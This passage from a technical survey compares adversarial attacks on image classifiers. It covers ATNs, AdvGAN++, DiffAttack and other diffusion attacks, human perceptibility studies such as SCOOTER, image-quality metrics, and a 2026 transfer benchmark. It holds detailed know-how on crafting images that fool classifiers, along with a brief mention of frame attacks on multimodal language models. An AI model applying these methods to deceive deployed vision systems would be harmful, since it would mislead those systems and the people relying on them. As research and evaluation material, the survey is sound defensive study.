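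Another test shows the same effect by accident. When Baluja and Fischer gave 1,000 digits separately to ten ATNs, one for each target, all ten attacks succeeded on 283 of them. They then ran the ATNs in sequence, each altering the previous one's output, and all ten succeeded on 741. Each pass faded the original digit a little more, which made the next attack easier. By the ninth pass, most digits were unrecognisable.

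These attacks worked poorly on classifiers they were not trained against. One ATN succeeded 82.5% of the time on the classifier it was trained against and between 7.7% and 28.9% of the time on four others. Training the same design against three classifiers at once raised its success rate on the remaining two to 34.7% and 64.1%.

### The ImageNet comparison

For ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer attacked Inception ResNet v2, a classifier with an error rate of 19.9% on ordinary photographs. They trained five kinds of network for each of four target classes and tested each network on 1,000 validation images. The table gives the share of the resulting images that the classifier labelled as the target.

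| Output | Architecture | Parameters | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | IR2-Base-Deconv | 3.4 million | 66.0% | 56.5% | 0.2% | 43.2% |
| Perturbation | IR2-Conv-FC | 233.7 million | 79.9% | 78.8% | 0.0% | 85.6% |
| Whole image | IR2-Base-Deconv | 3.4 million | 83.0% | 92.1% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Whole image | IR2-Resize-Conv | 3.8 million | 69.8% | 61.4% | 91.1% | 80.2% |
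| Whole image | IR2-Conv-Deconv | 12.8 million | 56.6% | 75.0% | 87.3% | 79.1% |

Only IR2-Base-Deconv was trained both ways. It reuses the first few layers of the classifier under attack and adds layers that enlarge the result back into an image. The version that generates the image directly beat the version that adds a perturbation by 17 points on binoculars, 36 on soccer ball, 88 on volcano and 45 on zebra. Chance in the choice of the 1,000 test images accounts for about three points either way, too little to explain the gaps between these eight networks. However, each figure comes from a single trained network, and nobody knows how much a second training run would have differed.

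Baluja and Fischer conclude that the autoencoding approach is superior, both in success and in how reliably it trains. That conclusion depends heavily on the volcano column. Without it, the perturbation network IR2-Conv-FC averages 81.4%, while the autoencoders IR2-Resize-Conv and IR2-Conv-Deconv average about 70%. IR2-Conv-FC is 18 times the size of the largest autoencoder, and it has no image version to compare with because it learned too slowly as an autoencoder. IR2-Base-Deconv still does better with images than with perturbations when volcano is left out, averaging 87.8% against 55.2%.

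The volcano failures are odd because Baluja and Fischer chose their settings using only volcano as the target. They searched for a learning rate, α and β in short runs of 1,600 steps, then trained all 20 networks for 6,400 steps with the same values. If they had chosen settings to suit the perturbation networks, those networks should have worked for volcano at least. The settings probably suited the autoencoders better, though the paper doesn't explain how they weighed one design against the other.

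Using the same settings for both designs may not be fair. A perturbation network starts close to the original photograph, so L_X starts low and nearly every change raises it. An autoencoder starts with a poor picture, so its training has to reduce a large L_X as well as fool the classifier. The same β and number of steps can therefore be about right for one design and badly wrong for the other.

### What each version learned

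Each perturbation network learned roughly one pattern, which it added in the same place in every photograph, usually along the edges or in a corner. IR2-Conv-FC, trained to make the classifier report a soccer ball, added a faint part of a ball to the lower left of every picture. Baluja and Fischer suggest that a pattern in the corner interferes less with the classifier's other leading answers, and training with the reranked list rewards this.

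A fixed pattern can be an effective attack. With a maximum-norm budget of 10, the universal perturbation of Poursaeed and colleagues changed VGG-16's answer 83.7% of the time, compared with 80.8% for their generator that made a separate perturbation for each image. Those attacks counted any change of label as a success, which is an easier task, but the results suggest that using one pattern does not alone explain the perturbation ATNs' low scores.

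The autoencoders fitted their changes to each picture. One darkened the lines on the tarmac under a space shuttle until they faintly suggested a zebra's stripes, and another added a few orange dots to a dog's face, which was enough to get it classified as "volcano". Their images also lost fine detail, because all three autoencoders shrink the picture internally before enlarging it, which loses the exact position of edges. If a pixel beside an edge is equally likely to be 0 or 1, choosing either value gives an average squared error of 0.5, while a grey of 0.5 always gives 0.25, so training pushes the output towards grey and blurs the edge.

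Blur also affects where the networks change an image. The autoencoder makes errors in areas of fine detail anyway, so replacing that detail with an adversarial texture adds little to the loss. In a picture of a dog against the sky, many of the networks left the sky almost unchanged and made large changes around the edges of the face. IR2-Base-Deconv and IR2-Conv-Deconv also tended to leave checkerboard patterns, a common fault of the layers they use to enlarge images. IR2-Resize-Conv avoids the checkerboard, but its pictures are very smooth.

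So the two versions of IR2-Base-Deconv probably made changes of quite different sizes. Baluja and Fischer write that the perturbation networks were much better at preserving the original image, and they show pictures of the differences, but they give no distortion figures for any of the 20 networks. On MNIST, lowering the penalty on distortion was enough on its own to raise the success rate by more than the 17-point gap on binoculars. Differences in distortion could account for part of the other gaps too, but without measurements there is no way to say how much.

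In *CAAD 2018*, Dong, Zhang and Yu (2018) changed an ATN's loss so that its output stayed within a strict maximum-norm limit, and they took second place in the untargeted task of that year's attack contest. They didn't train the network both to add a perturbation and to generate the image directly.

### AdvGAN++

Mangla, Jandial and colleagues (2019), in *AdvGAN++*, replaced AdvGAN's perturbation generator with one that outputs the image:

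x' = G(z, h(x))

Here z is random noise and h(x) is the output of the last convolutional layer of the classifier under attack. The generator does not take the photograph itself as input. Mangla and colleagues reasoned that a classifier's internal features are more vulnerable to adversarial changes than the input pixels, and so a better starting point. They kept AdvGAN's discriminator, and their loss also includes the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class and a penalty on the Euclidean distance between x' and x.

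The gains over AdvGAN on undefended classifiers were small. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 97.2% compared with AdvGAN's 94.7% for ResNet-32, and 99.92% compared with 99.3% for a Wide ResNet. On MNIST, it was 98.4% compared with 97.9%, but 97.9% seems to be the wrong baseline. Xiao and colleagues reported 97.9% for their model A and 98.3% for model C, and Mangla and colleagues use model C's figures in their tests on defended networks. Using 98.3% as the baseline reduces the lead to 0.1 percentage points.

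The leads on defended networks look much larger. The three defences are kinds of adversarial training that use images from a one-step attack, a repeated attack or attacks on several networks. The attacker builds each image against the undefended network. The third and fourth columns give AdvGAN's success rate, each as printed in a different paper.

| Network | Training images | AdvGAN, in Mangla and colleagues | AdvGAN, in Xiao and colleagues | AdvGAN++ |
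|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model C | One-step | 18.7% | 18.7% | 20.02% |
| | Repeated | 13.5% | 12.6% | 27.31% |
| | Several networks | 12.6% | 13.5% | 28.01% |
| ResNet-32 | One-step | 16.03% | 16.03% | 29.36% |
| | Repeated | 14.32% | 29.47% | 32.34% |
| | Several networks | 29.47% | 14.32% | 34.74% |
| Wide ResNet | One-step | 14.26% | 14.26% | 26.12% |
| | Repeated | 13.94% | 20.75% | 43.2% |
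| | Several networks | 20.75% | 13.94% | 23.54% |

Both papers report the same AdvGAN numbers, but with the labels of two of the three defences swapped. If Xiao and colleagues have the labels right, and the AdvGAN++ column is labelled correctly, AdvGAN++ leads by about 3 points instead of 18 on ResNet-32 after training on repeated attacks. Either way, AdvGAN++ is ahead in all nine rows and averages 29.4%, compared with 17.1% for AdvGAN.

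The matching digits suggest a bigger problem, that Mangla and colleagues copied their baseline instead of running it. Xiao and colleagues ran targeted attacks under a maximum-norm limit. AdvGAN++ is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. Mangla and colleagues include a distance limit ε in their problem definition but give no value for it, and they show only a few example pictures, with no distortion figures. An easier goal and a looser limit could explain AdvGAN++'s entire lead.

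Even a clean rerun would not separate the effects of two changes, because AdvGAN++ replaced the input as well as the output. Baluja and Fischer had tried a similar change to the input alone, giving their MNIST autoencoders the activations of one of the classifier's later layers in addition to the image. Success rose by up to 6.3 points in some of the nine settings and fell by up to 2.7 in others. These results make the features a less obvious source of a large gain, but they aren't strong evidence against the idea behind AdvGAN++, since those networks still received the image.

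Untargeted tests of AdvGAN++ also need a check for errors caused by poor reconstruction alone, which targeted attacks mostly don't need. The generator rebuilds the photograph from features that a classifier computed for classification, so some detail is inevitably lost. A classifier may mislabel a poor reconstruction even without an attack, and an untargeted test counts that error as a success.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

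Two other generators can at least be compared under the same perturbation limit. The generator in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* outputs the perturbation δ, and the one in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* outputs an image that the attack clips to the limit. Both use the same family of network and have full access to the classifier. With a limit of 7 and training on ImageNet, the image generator fooled VGG-16 98.6% of the time and the perturbation generator 66.9%. On Inception v3, the rates were 91.0% and 85.3%.

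That isn't good evidence for direct generation, because the losses differed. Naseer and colleagues, who built the image generator, trained it with a relativistic loss, which compares the classifier's scores for the adversarial image with its scores for the clean one. When they changed only the loss and tested on four networks the generator hadn't trained against, the relativistic version did 7 to 9 points better than ordinary cross-entropy. The loss therefore matters, as it did for AdvGAN, though this gain can't simply be subtracted from the gap on VGG-16, where the generator had access to the network.

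*Generating Adversarial Examples With Conditional Generative Adversarial Net* (2019) describes both kinds of generator. One turns noise into a complete attack image, and the other adds its output to an existing image and normalises the sum. The second produced better-looking images. This is the opposite of the ATN result, but it concerns appearance rather than attack success, and the first generator had no photograph to work from.

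### Work since 2025

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary only the form of the output. Recent papers on generators test other parts of the design. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) varies how the generator learns which class to aim for and how the image is masked during training. *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025) gives the generator the original photograph at every step, because applying AdvGAN repeatedly makes the perturbation grow quickly.

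Researchers may not run the test because they regard the two forms as interchangeable. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) defines the adversarial image as x + δ and, a few lines later, as the output of a generator, G(x), with the same cap on δ. The two definitions are algebraically compatible, but treating them as interchangeable obscures the choice between generating the perturbation and generating the image, which may affect training.

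The largest recent benchmark doesn't settle the matter either. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) puts attacks that use generators into one class, whether they output images or perturbations. It even describes Naseer's generator as producing a perturbation, though that generator outputs a whole image. Naseer's generator averaged 69.6% over the thirteen test models, while the self-supervised generator from 2025, which also outputs whole images, averaged 58.5%. Networks with the same form of output can therefore differ by 11 points for other reasons.

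The best-matched recent comparison is outside image classification, in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, which attacks networks that label each point of a laser scan. Its additive attacks start from scans that the diffusion model has already generated, so both kinds of attack share the generator's faults. At nearly equal realism (scores of 106.9 and 108.6, where lower is better), the additive attack cut the attacked network's performance by 53.3% and the diffusion attack by 46.8%. Matching realism makes this comparison clearly better than the ATN experiment, but the search methods still differ completely, since one follows pixel gradients and the other steers a diffusion model.

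### The experiment that would isolate the output

A fair test would use one architecture, one loss, one set of photographs and one budget, and change only the last step:

perturbation version: x' = x + clip(G(x), −ε, ε)

image version: x' = clip(H(x), x − ε, x + ε)

Both versions clip the final image to the valid range. If H(x) = x + G(x), the two formulas give the same image. The perturbation version is an image generator with a shortcut that adds the photograph directly to the output, and the experiment tests whether that shortcut helps or hurts. The experiment should leave out the tanh used in the original perturbation network, because it alters pixels even when G(x) is zero.

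The shortcut also changes where training starts. The image version begins far from the photograph, where clipping can block learning. If a pixel is 120, the budget is 10 and H outputs 60, the clipped value is 110, and a small change to H doesn't change that value. The high success rates of Naseer's generator show that training can succeed despite this, but it may take time. A third network, an image version that learns to reproduce photographs before it learns to attack, would test the effect of the starting point. If it caught up with whichever of the first two versions was ahead, the gap between them would have come from the starting point.

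Each version needs its own learning rate and loss weights, tuned with the same number of trials on target classes excluded from the final test. Each also needs several training runs from different random starting weights, because a 5-point gap between the versions would mean little if two runs of the same version can differ by that much.

The comparison needs several budgets, because one method's lead can shrink as the budget grows, as it does between Poursaeed's generator and Naseer's. Testing several budgets would also allow any advantage found for images or perturbations to be expressed as an equivalent increase in budget. In *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025), an improved attack with a budget of 8, 10 or 12 beat the ordinary momentum attack at the next larger budget, so the improvement was equivalent to about 2 extra levels per pixel value.

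Attacks with the same cap can change the image by very different amounts, so the experiment should also measure the average change and estimate how visible it is. Alternatively, researchers could fix the success rate and compare the distortion. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), which simulates damage to traffic signs, sets its attack strength to reach about 98% success and then uses structural similarity to judge realism. Training both versions of an ATN to that success rate and comparing their distortion would be more informative than the original table.

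The version that generates the image directly needs one more control, a copy of the network trained only to reproduce photographs. If the classifier mislabels 6% of the copy's output, up to 6 percentage points of an untargeted success rate may come from blur introduced by reproducing the photograph. The attacker should measure distortion from the real photograph, not from the copy's reproduction, because people would see the blur too.

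None of this would settle the question for attacks that start from noise, such as Tsai's Adaptive GAN. They have no photograph to add a perturbation to, so making them output a perturbation would change the task.

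## Does the image still look untouched to people?

Whether people can see a change from the original, whether the image looks natural on its own, and whether it still shows the same object are separate questions. A slightly blurred photograph of a zebra may look altered beside the original but pass for an ordinary poor photograph on its own, and still clearly show a zebra. Papers often call an attack "imperceptible" after testing only one of the three.

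Additive attacks with a small budget are meant to pass the strictest test, in which people compare the altered image with the original. If nobody can tell the two apart, the altered image must also look natural and keep its label. Once the budget is large enough for people to see the speckle, the image may look unnatural but usually keeps its label. An image generated from noise has no original, so it only has to look natural and show the intended class. Attacks that rework a photograph with a diffusion model fall in between. The DiffAttack paper has "imperceptible" in its title, but the method sets no limit on pixel changes, so a more realistic goal is an image that looks natural to someone who hasn't seen the original.

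Each question needs its own kind of study. To test which label people give an image, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) shows it with a button for each class and another marked "Cannot tell". Without that option, people who recognised nothing would have to guess, and with ten classes they would be right about 10% of the time. *SteeringFrames* (2026) attacks multimodal language models by putting a frame around a photograph. Anyone can see the frame, so the study asks which of two images looks more suspicious, since a strange-looking frame could still make people suspect an attack.

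### Why the size of a change is a poor guide

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) tested whether any norm can predict when people notice a change. Participants strengthened a perturbation to a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat until they could just notice a difference. The analysis covers the 42 of 68 participants who passed every attention check. If a norm matched human perception, all perturbations of the same photograph would become noticeable at the same value of that norm.

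How large a change had to be before people noticed it depended on the kind of change. On the cat, the median participant noticed a change to a patch of 101 by 101 pixels at a maximum norm of 12, but noticed a change to a patch of 8 by 12 pixels only at 35. On the macaw, people noticed PGD's pattern at a root-mean-square change (the square root of the average squared change) of about 2 levels, calculated from the Euclidean norm. When every pixel value moved towards mid-grey by an equal amount, they noticed only at about 8.5 levels.

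Using a different norm doesn't help. If a perturbation changes s values by a levels each, its size under the norm with exponent p is

‖δ‖ₚ = a · s^(1/p)

Two perturbations with the same s and a therefore have the same size under every norm. *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense* (Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli, 2024) points out that norms treat an image as a plain list of numbers and ignore where each pixel is. Shuffling a perturbation's entries leaves all its norms unchanged. But the position of the changes can affect whether people notice them. When Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat picture, the typical participant noticed the changes at 62 levels when they were scattered at random and at 37 when they were around the eyes.

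In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants were fairly consistent in choosing the images most similar to an original. On average, they differed from one another by less than one choice, but they differed by more than one from the ranking given by the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes).

The experiment by Sen and colleagues also casts doubt on the usual budgets. In the panda image, the one-step attack became noticeable at an average change of about 4 levels per pixel value, half the common budget of 8. However, the participants were looking for a change and could go back to the original, so someone who sees only the altered picture would probably miss more.

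### What the quality measures capture

Most papers judge appearance with automatic measures instead of people. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the root-mean-square change r:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / r)

A change of 10 levels gives a PSNR of 28.1 decibels, and a change of 20 gives 22.1. PSNR is the Euclidean norm on another scale, so it has the same weaknesses.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the two images in small windows. For each window it multiplies a brightness term by a pattern term:

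SSIM = (2mm' + C₁)/(m² + m'² + C₁) · (2s + C₂)/(v + v' + C₂)

Here m and m' are the average pixel values in the two windows, v and v' are their variances, and s is their covariance, which is high when the same pixels are bright in both. The constants, about 6.5 and 58.5, prevent division by numbers close to zero.

Suppose four neighbouring pixels have the values 100, 104, 100 and 104. Brightening each by 10 gives 110, 114, 110 and 114. Speckling them, by adding 10 to the first and last and subtracting 10 from the middle two, gives 110, 94, 90 and 114. PSNR is 28.1 decibels for both changes, but SSIM is 0.996 for the brightened pixels and 0.40 for the speckled ones. SSIM reflects the difference between an even shift and noise, which mattered so much to people looking at the macaw.

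LPIPS passes both images through a trained neural network and measures how far apart their features are, so a lower value means a closer match. FID also uses a network's features, but compares whole sets of images instead of pairs. Pairing each adversarial image with the wrong original would make PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS much worse but leave FID unchanged. FID is therefore closer to a test of naturalness, and the others to a test of whether the image changed, but none of the four checks whether the label is still correct.

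Sen and colleagues found that neither SSIM nor distances between a network's features matched their participants' judgements. The pixel norm with p = 3 matched them best of the measures they tried, but they rejected it as a model of human vision too.

### SCOOTER: 346 people and six attacks

In *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), 346 people rated images from six attacks. Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 106 images, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty were unaltered ImageNet photographs, 50 were adversarial images from a single attack, and six were attention checks. This gave 17,300 ratings of unaltered photographs and 17,300 of adversarial images.

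The researchers call what they measured "imperceptibility". Participants didn't see the original beside the altered image, so the ratings measure whether an image looks unmodified on its own. Their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example also requires people to give the image its original label, but the study didn't ask anyone to name the object.

The attacks started from 2,966 photographs, each chosen to show one object and no obvious editing. Each attack had to make a ResNet-50, trained to resist perturbations with a maximum norm of 4, give any wrong label. Three of the attacks change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, while cAdv and Natural Color Fool (NCF) recolour separate regions. The other three, DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP (the probabilistic method of Zhang, Zhang and Wischik), use diffusion models.

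| Attack | Type | Success on the network | Mean rating, adversarial | Mean rating, unaltered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

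These averages aren't shares of images judged modified, but they are all below zero, so raters leaned towards "modified" for every attack.

A study may find no significant difference between two averages simply because it has too few participants. The 15 volunteers in *SteeringFrames* didn't rate its trained frames as significantly more suspicious than ordinary ones, but the study was too small to rule out a slight difference. Fazlija and colleagues instead looked for evidence that the gap between average ratings was smaller than 0.2 points. They chose that tolerance because the average rating of unaltered photographs varied by roughly that much across simulated groups of 50 participants. None of the attacks passed this test, and even AdvPP's gap was more than five times the tolerance.

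Fazlija and colleagues expected all three diffusion attacks to look more convincing than all three colour attacks. The diffusion attacks did better on average, at −1.02 against −1.47, but SemanticAdv, the simplest of the six, was rated more real than DiffAttack and ACA. Convincing fakes seem to have made people more suspicious of real photographs. The ACA and AdvPP groups trusted the unaltered photographs less and took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 18 or 19 for the others. Because of this lower trust, ACA comes out slightly ahead of SemanticAdv, but only when attacks are compared by the gap between ratings of altered and unaltered images.

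Each attack had different flaws. DiffAttack left some textures unrealistically smooth and damaged any writing in the picture. AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed backgrounds. ACA produced what the researchers describe as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object drawn abstractly. Such a picture could look natural but still differ noticeably from the original, or no longer fit its original label.

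The ratings don't compare the attacks at equal strength. Participants saw only images that had fooled the network, about 240 for AdvPP and more than 2,700 for NCF. AdvPP's ratings may be good partly because its images came from photographs that needed little change. The order of the six attacks by success is nearly the reverse of their order by realism. GA-DMI-FSA, which looks for the smallest change that fools a group of other networks, fits the same pattern. Its images were rated level with AdvPP's, averaging −0.52 in a seventh study with 50 more participants, but the attack fooled the robust network only 3.6% of the time.

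The choice of network probably made all the attacks look worse, because attackers have to make larger changes to fool a network that resists small ones. Image size may have given raters another clue. DiffAttack and AdvPP produced pictures of 224 by 224 and 256 by 256 pixels, while nearly all the unaltered photographs kept their original dimensions. The study included no attack with a pixel budget, so it can't show whether direct generation looks better than adding a perturbation.

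### Checking the automatic measures against the ratings

Fazlija and colleagues also computed FID with features from a newer network, DINOv2. This version ranked NCF first and AdvPP last, the opposite of the human ratings. They take this as a warning against relying on such measures, but the number of images probably explains part of it. Fréchet distances tend to be larger for smaller sets, and NCF had 11 times as many images as AdvPP. The kernel distance, a related measure designed to avoid this bias, ranked SemanticAdv first and AdvPP second. People's average ratings of the adversarial images had the same top two in reverse order. The kernel distance still ranked DiffAttack's and ACA's images below NCF's, which people found the least convincing.

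Measures that compare each image with its original didn't match people's ratings much better. Of the 15 the researchers tested, TOPIQ, which uses a trained network, followed the ratings most consistently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for SemanticAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack and between −0.06 and 0.14 for the other four attacks.

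The colour attack cAdv shows that a single score can mislead. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* reports an SSIM of 0.98 for cAdv's images, the highest of eight attacks, but raters in SCOOTER found cAdv's images nearly the least convincing. The two papers attacked different networks, so the images weren't the same, but a recoloured region can look wrong even when its pattern of light and dark is almost intact.

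Scores computed without the original image can mislead in the other direction. In the same tests, an automatic aesthetic score averaged 4.99 for the unaltered photographs and 5.39 for images from the full version of APA. A diffusion model may make a photograph more attractive while changing its content.

### A smaller study that includes additive attacks

Shaar and colleagues compared both kinds of attack in one user study. They showed eight participants one image at a time and asked whether it was original or modified. The set contained 50 clean photographs and 50 images from each of four attacks. P2FA and GI-FGSM, a variant of the momentum attack, change pixels, while DiffAttack and the researchers' own Latent Transfer Attack (LTA) change a latent code. The table shows the answers alongside the automatic measures for images made with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

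| Images | Judged original | PSNR | Root-mean-square change | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 91.5% | | | | | |
| DiffAttack | 57.0% | 23.3 dB | about 17 | 0.757 | 0.124 | 49.0 |
| GI-FGSM | 19.2% | 25.9 dB | about 13 | 0.718 | 0.323 | 95.8 |
| LTA | 19.0% | 22.3 dB | about 20 | 0.742 | 0.235 | 96.9 |
| P2FA | 11.5% | 26.9 dB | about 12 | 0.765 | 0.232 | 121.1 |

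DiffAttack changed the pixels more than either additive attack, yet people mistook its images for originals three to five times as often. P2FA had the best PSNR and SSIM of the four and fooled people least. This comparison is the best evidence here that a diffusion model can make a larger change look more natural.

Using a generative model doesn't by itself make an attack hard to notice, however. LTA searches the latent code of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder without running the diffusion process, and people spotted its images about as often as GI-FGSM's. LTA fooled unseen networks much more often than DiffAttack did, so its images may be easier to spot than DiffAttack's partly because the attack is stronger.

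DiffAttack's 57.0% is better compared with the 91.5% for clean photographs than with the 50% expected from guessing. People called DiffAttack's images modified 43% of the time, against 8.5% for clean photographs. Some false alarms are normal, so people would still call images from an undetectable attack modified about as often as clean ones. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), 7.4% of the ratings given to unaltered images described them as conspicuously altered.

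DiffAttack did much worse in SCOOTER, where its images averaged −1.39. The robust network there may have required larger changes, and the participants had practised spotting edited pictures. Shaar and colleagues call their result a directional signal because they had few participants. If all eight judged every image, each percentage is based on 400 answers, but eight people's habits could easily shift it by several points.

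FID ranked the four attacks in the same order as the participants did, the reverse of its performance in SCOOTER. Four attacks are too few to establish that FID works, especially when two of them are practically tied.

### What the autoencoder changes without an attack

Shaar and colleagues also passed photographs through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder without attacking them. The results had a PSNR of 25.98 decibels, which means a root-mean-square change of about 13 levels out of 255.

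An attack with a maximum-norm budget of 8 can't produce a root-mean-square change above 8, so its PSNR is always at least 30.1 decibels. The autoencoder alone produces a root-mean-square change above 8, so direct attacks that use it can't meet the usual pixel budgets unless a later step clips the image back towards the photograph. LTA has a nominal budget of 16 but enforces it only through a penalty, and the average root-mean-square difference between its images and the originals is about 20 levels. Its comparison with additive attacks at the same nominal budget is therefore not an equal one.

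If the reconstruction error and the attack's own change are unrelated, their squares add up to the square of LTA's total change, and reconstruction accounts for roughly 40% of that square (13² out of 20²). This figure is for 256 by 256 pixel images and this autoencoder, so the error may be larger or smaller in other direct attacks. A generator that starts from noise avoids this error because it has no photograph to reconstruct, although its images may have other flaws.

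People may not notice a loss of 13 levels. The reconstructed photographs had an SSIM of 0.84, an LPIPS of 0.118 and an FID of 34.6, all better than those of the four attacks. Slightly altered fur or grass can look natural to someone without the original for comparison, whereas speckle of the same size stands out in a clear sky. Neither user study included reconstructed photographs, so it isn't known how many of the "modified" answers for DiffAttack were reactions to the autoencoder. Showing participants the same photographs after reconstruction alone would separate the autoencoder's effect from the attack's. If people judged 80% of those to be original, for example, about a third of the drop from 91.5% to 57.0% would come from the autoencoder and the rest from the attack.

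## Transfer to other models and resistance to defences

Attackers who can't inspect a target need images that fool networks other than the surrogate, often after a defence has cleaned the images. Chen and colleagues, who built DiffAttack, argue that direct generation should help with both, because the fine noise of pixel attacks overfits the surrogate and is easy to remove, while a diffusion model changes larger, meaningful patterns. In the largest recent benchmark, however, the attack that transferred best adds a bounded perturbation, and many other additive attacks also beat DiffAttack.

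### The February 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran about a hundred untargeted attacks on the 1,000 ImageNet-Compatible photographs. Their default surrogate was ResNet-50, and their stated budget was a maximum norm of 16 out of 255. They tested the attacks against eight undefended classifiers (four convolutional networks, including the surrogate, and four transformers) and five defences.

The overall average gives all thirteen targets equal weight, so it mixes success on the surrogate, transfer and resistance to defences. The table's third column therefore leaves out ResNet-50, and its last column gives the result for DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model.

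| Attack | All 13 targets | Seven other classifiers | Five defences | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated steps | 27.7% | 19.6% | 24.6% | 8.7% |
| Momentum | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5% | 13.3% |
| DiffAttack | 48.2% | 45.2% | 43.6% | 34.3% |
| GRA | 67.9% | 71.7% | 56.6% | 41.3% |
| LTP | 75.1% | 87.5% | 52.7% | 26.0% |
| MEF | 77.5% | 86.7% | 60.3% | 44.3% |
| OPS | 91.2% | 96.5% | 82.0% | 88.9% |

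GRA, MEF and OPS all compute pixel changes from gradients. GRA averages the gradient over nearby images. MEF searches for an image in a flat region of the loss, where small further changes don't undo the attack. OPS computes its gradients through random transformations and perturbations, so its changes must work under many conditions.

LTP, the trained generator that NAT was designed to improve on, beats DiffAttack by 27 points overall but trails it by 8 under DiffPure. The three strongest gradient attacks in the table beat DiffAttack both overall and under DiffPure. Diffusion purification therefore reverses the order of LTP and DiffAttack, but it doesn't put direct generation ahead of adding a perturbation.

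It is also unclear whether LTP represents perturbation generators, because Wang and colleagues' descriptions don't reliably separate networks that output perturbations from those that output whole images. The surrogate is uncertain too. Three of the seven attacks in the generator category succeeded 18 to 22 percentage points more often on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, which would be odd if ResNet-50 had been their surrogate. LTP fooled both networks more than 99% of the time, so its scores don't show which one it was trained against.

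Wang and colleagues advise against ranking attacks across categories, because an attacker can combine a better gradient rule with image transformations or a better surrogate. That is a good reason not to compare category averages, but an additive attack still had the highest score.

The scores against defences can overstate an attack's effect because the benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, including labels that would have been wrong without an attack. Against the adversarially trained network, the basic repeated attack scored 39.7%, LTP 41.1% and DiffAttack 45.7%. Most of the weaker attacks scored close to 40%, so the network probably mislabels about that share of unaltered photographs. If so, DiffAttack caused a wrong label on about one in ten of the photographs that the network would have labelled correctly, and LTP on about one in forty.

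Targeted attacks largely avoid this problem, since an ordinary mistake rarely matches the attacker's chosen class. M3D, the best targeted generator in the benchmark, averaged 46.8% over the thirteen targets, but only 0.2% against the adversarially trained network and 1.7% against DiffPure.

### Did DiffAttack keep to the budget?

Wang and colleagues state one budget for all their attacks, but they probably didn't enforce it on DiffAttack. Chen and colleagues designed DiffAttack without a limit on how much a pixel can change. In one of their examples, the additive attacks change a pixel by at most 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1 (16 of 255 levels), while DiffAttack changes one by as much as 0.84 (214 levels). The released code, *diff_latent_attack.py*, keeps each pixel between black and white and prints the largest change, but it doesn't limit how far a pixel can move from its value in the original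 photograph.

Wang and colleagues don't say whether they clipped the changes to their images. Shaar and colleagues also ran DiffAttack with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, without clipping, and their images changed too much on average to fit within a budget of 16. Their success rates are within 2.1 points of the benchmark's on all eight classifiers and within 1.2 points on four of the five defences. If Wang and colleagues had clipped the largest changes, their scores would probably have been noticeably lower than Shaar and colleagues'.

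The extra freedom should have helped DiffAttack. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* notes that a larger budget generally makes attacks more effective, including on models the attacker can't inspect. An unfairly tight budget is therefore unlikely to explain DiffAttack's low score.

In their tests, Chen and colleagues gave DiffAttack a similar advantage over trained generators. They set no limit on DiffAttack but limited the generators to changes of 10, because a limit of 16 badly distorted the pictures. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, DiffAttack lowered the other networks' average accuracy to 38.2%, while the generator of Naseer and colleagues lowered it to 58.8%. In the 2026 benchmark, with a stated limit of 16, that generator beat DiffAttack by 21 points. The two tests also used different target networks, so the change in limits may explain only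 part of the reversal.

DiffAttack transfers less well to other models than it could, because parts of it preserve the photograph's structure. Chen and colleagues measured the loss by removing those parts. They also strengthened the additive attack S²I-FGSM with momentum and random resizing. VGG-19 was again the surrogate.

| Attack | Other networks' accuracy | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| S²I-FGSM | 49.0% | 82.9 | 0.155 |
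| S²I-FGSM, strengthened | 26.2% | 104.5 | 0.295 |
| DiffAttack | 38.2% | 63.9 | 0.150 |
| DiffAttack, no structure control | 25.5% | 96.2 | 0.279 |

In the second and fourth rows, where the two attacks transfer about equally well, most of DiffAttack's advantage in image quality disappears. Its higher image quality in the usual comparison comes partly from using a weaker attack.

### Latent Transfer Attack

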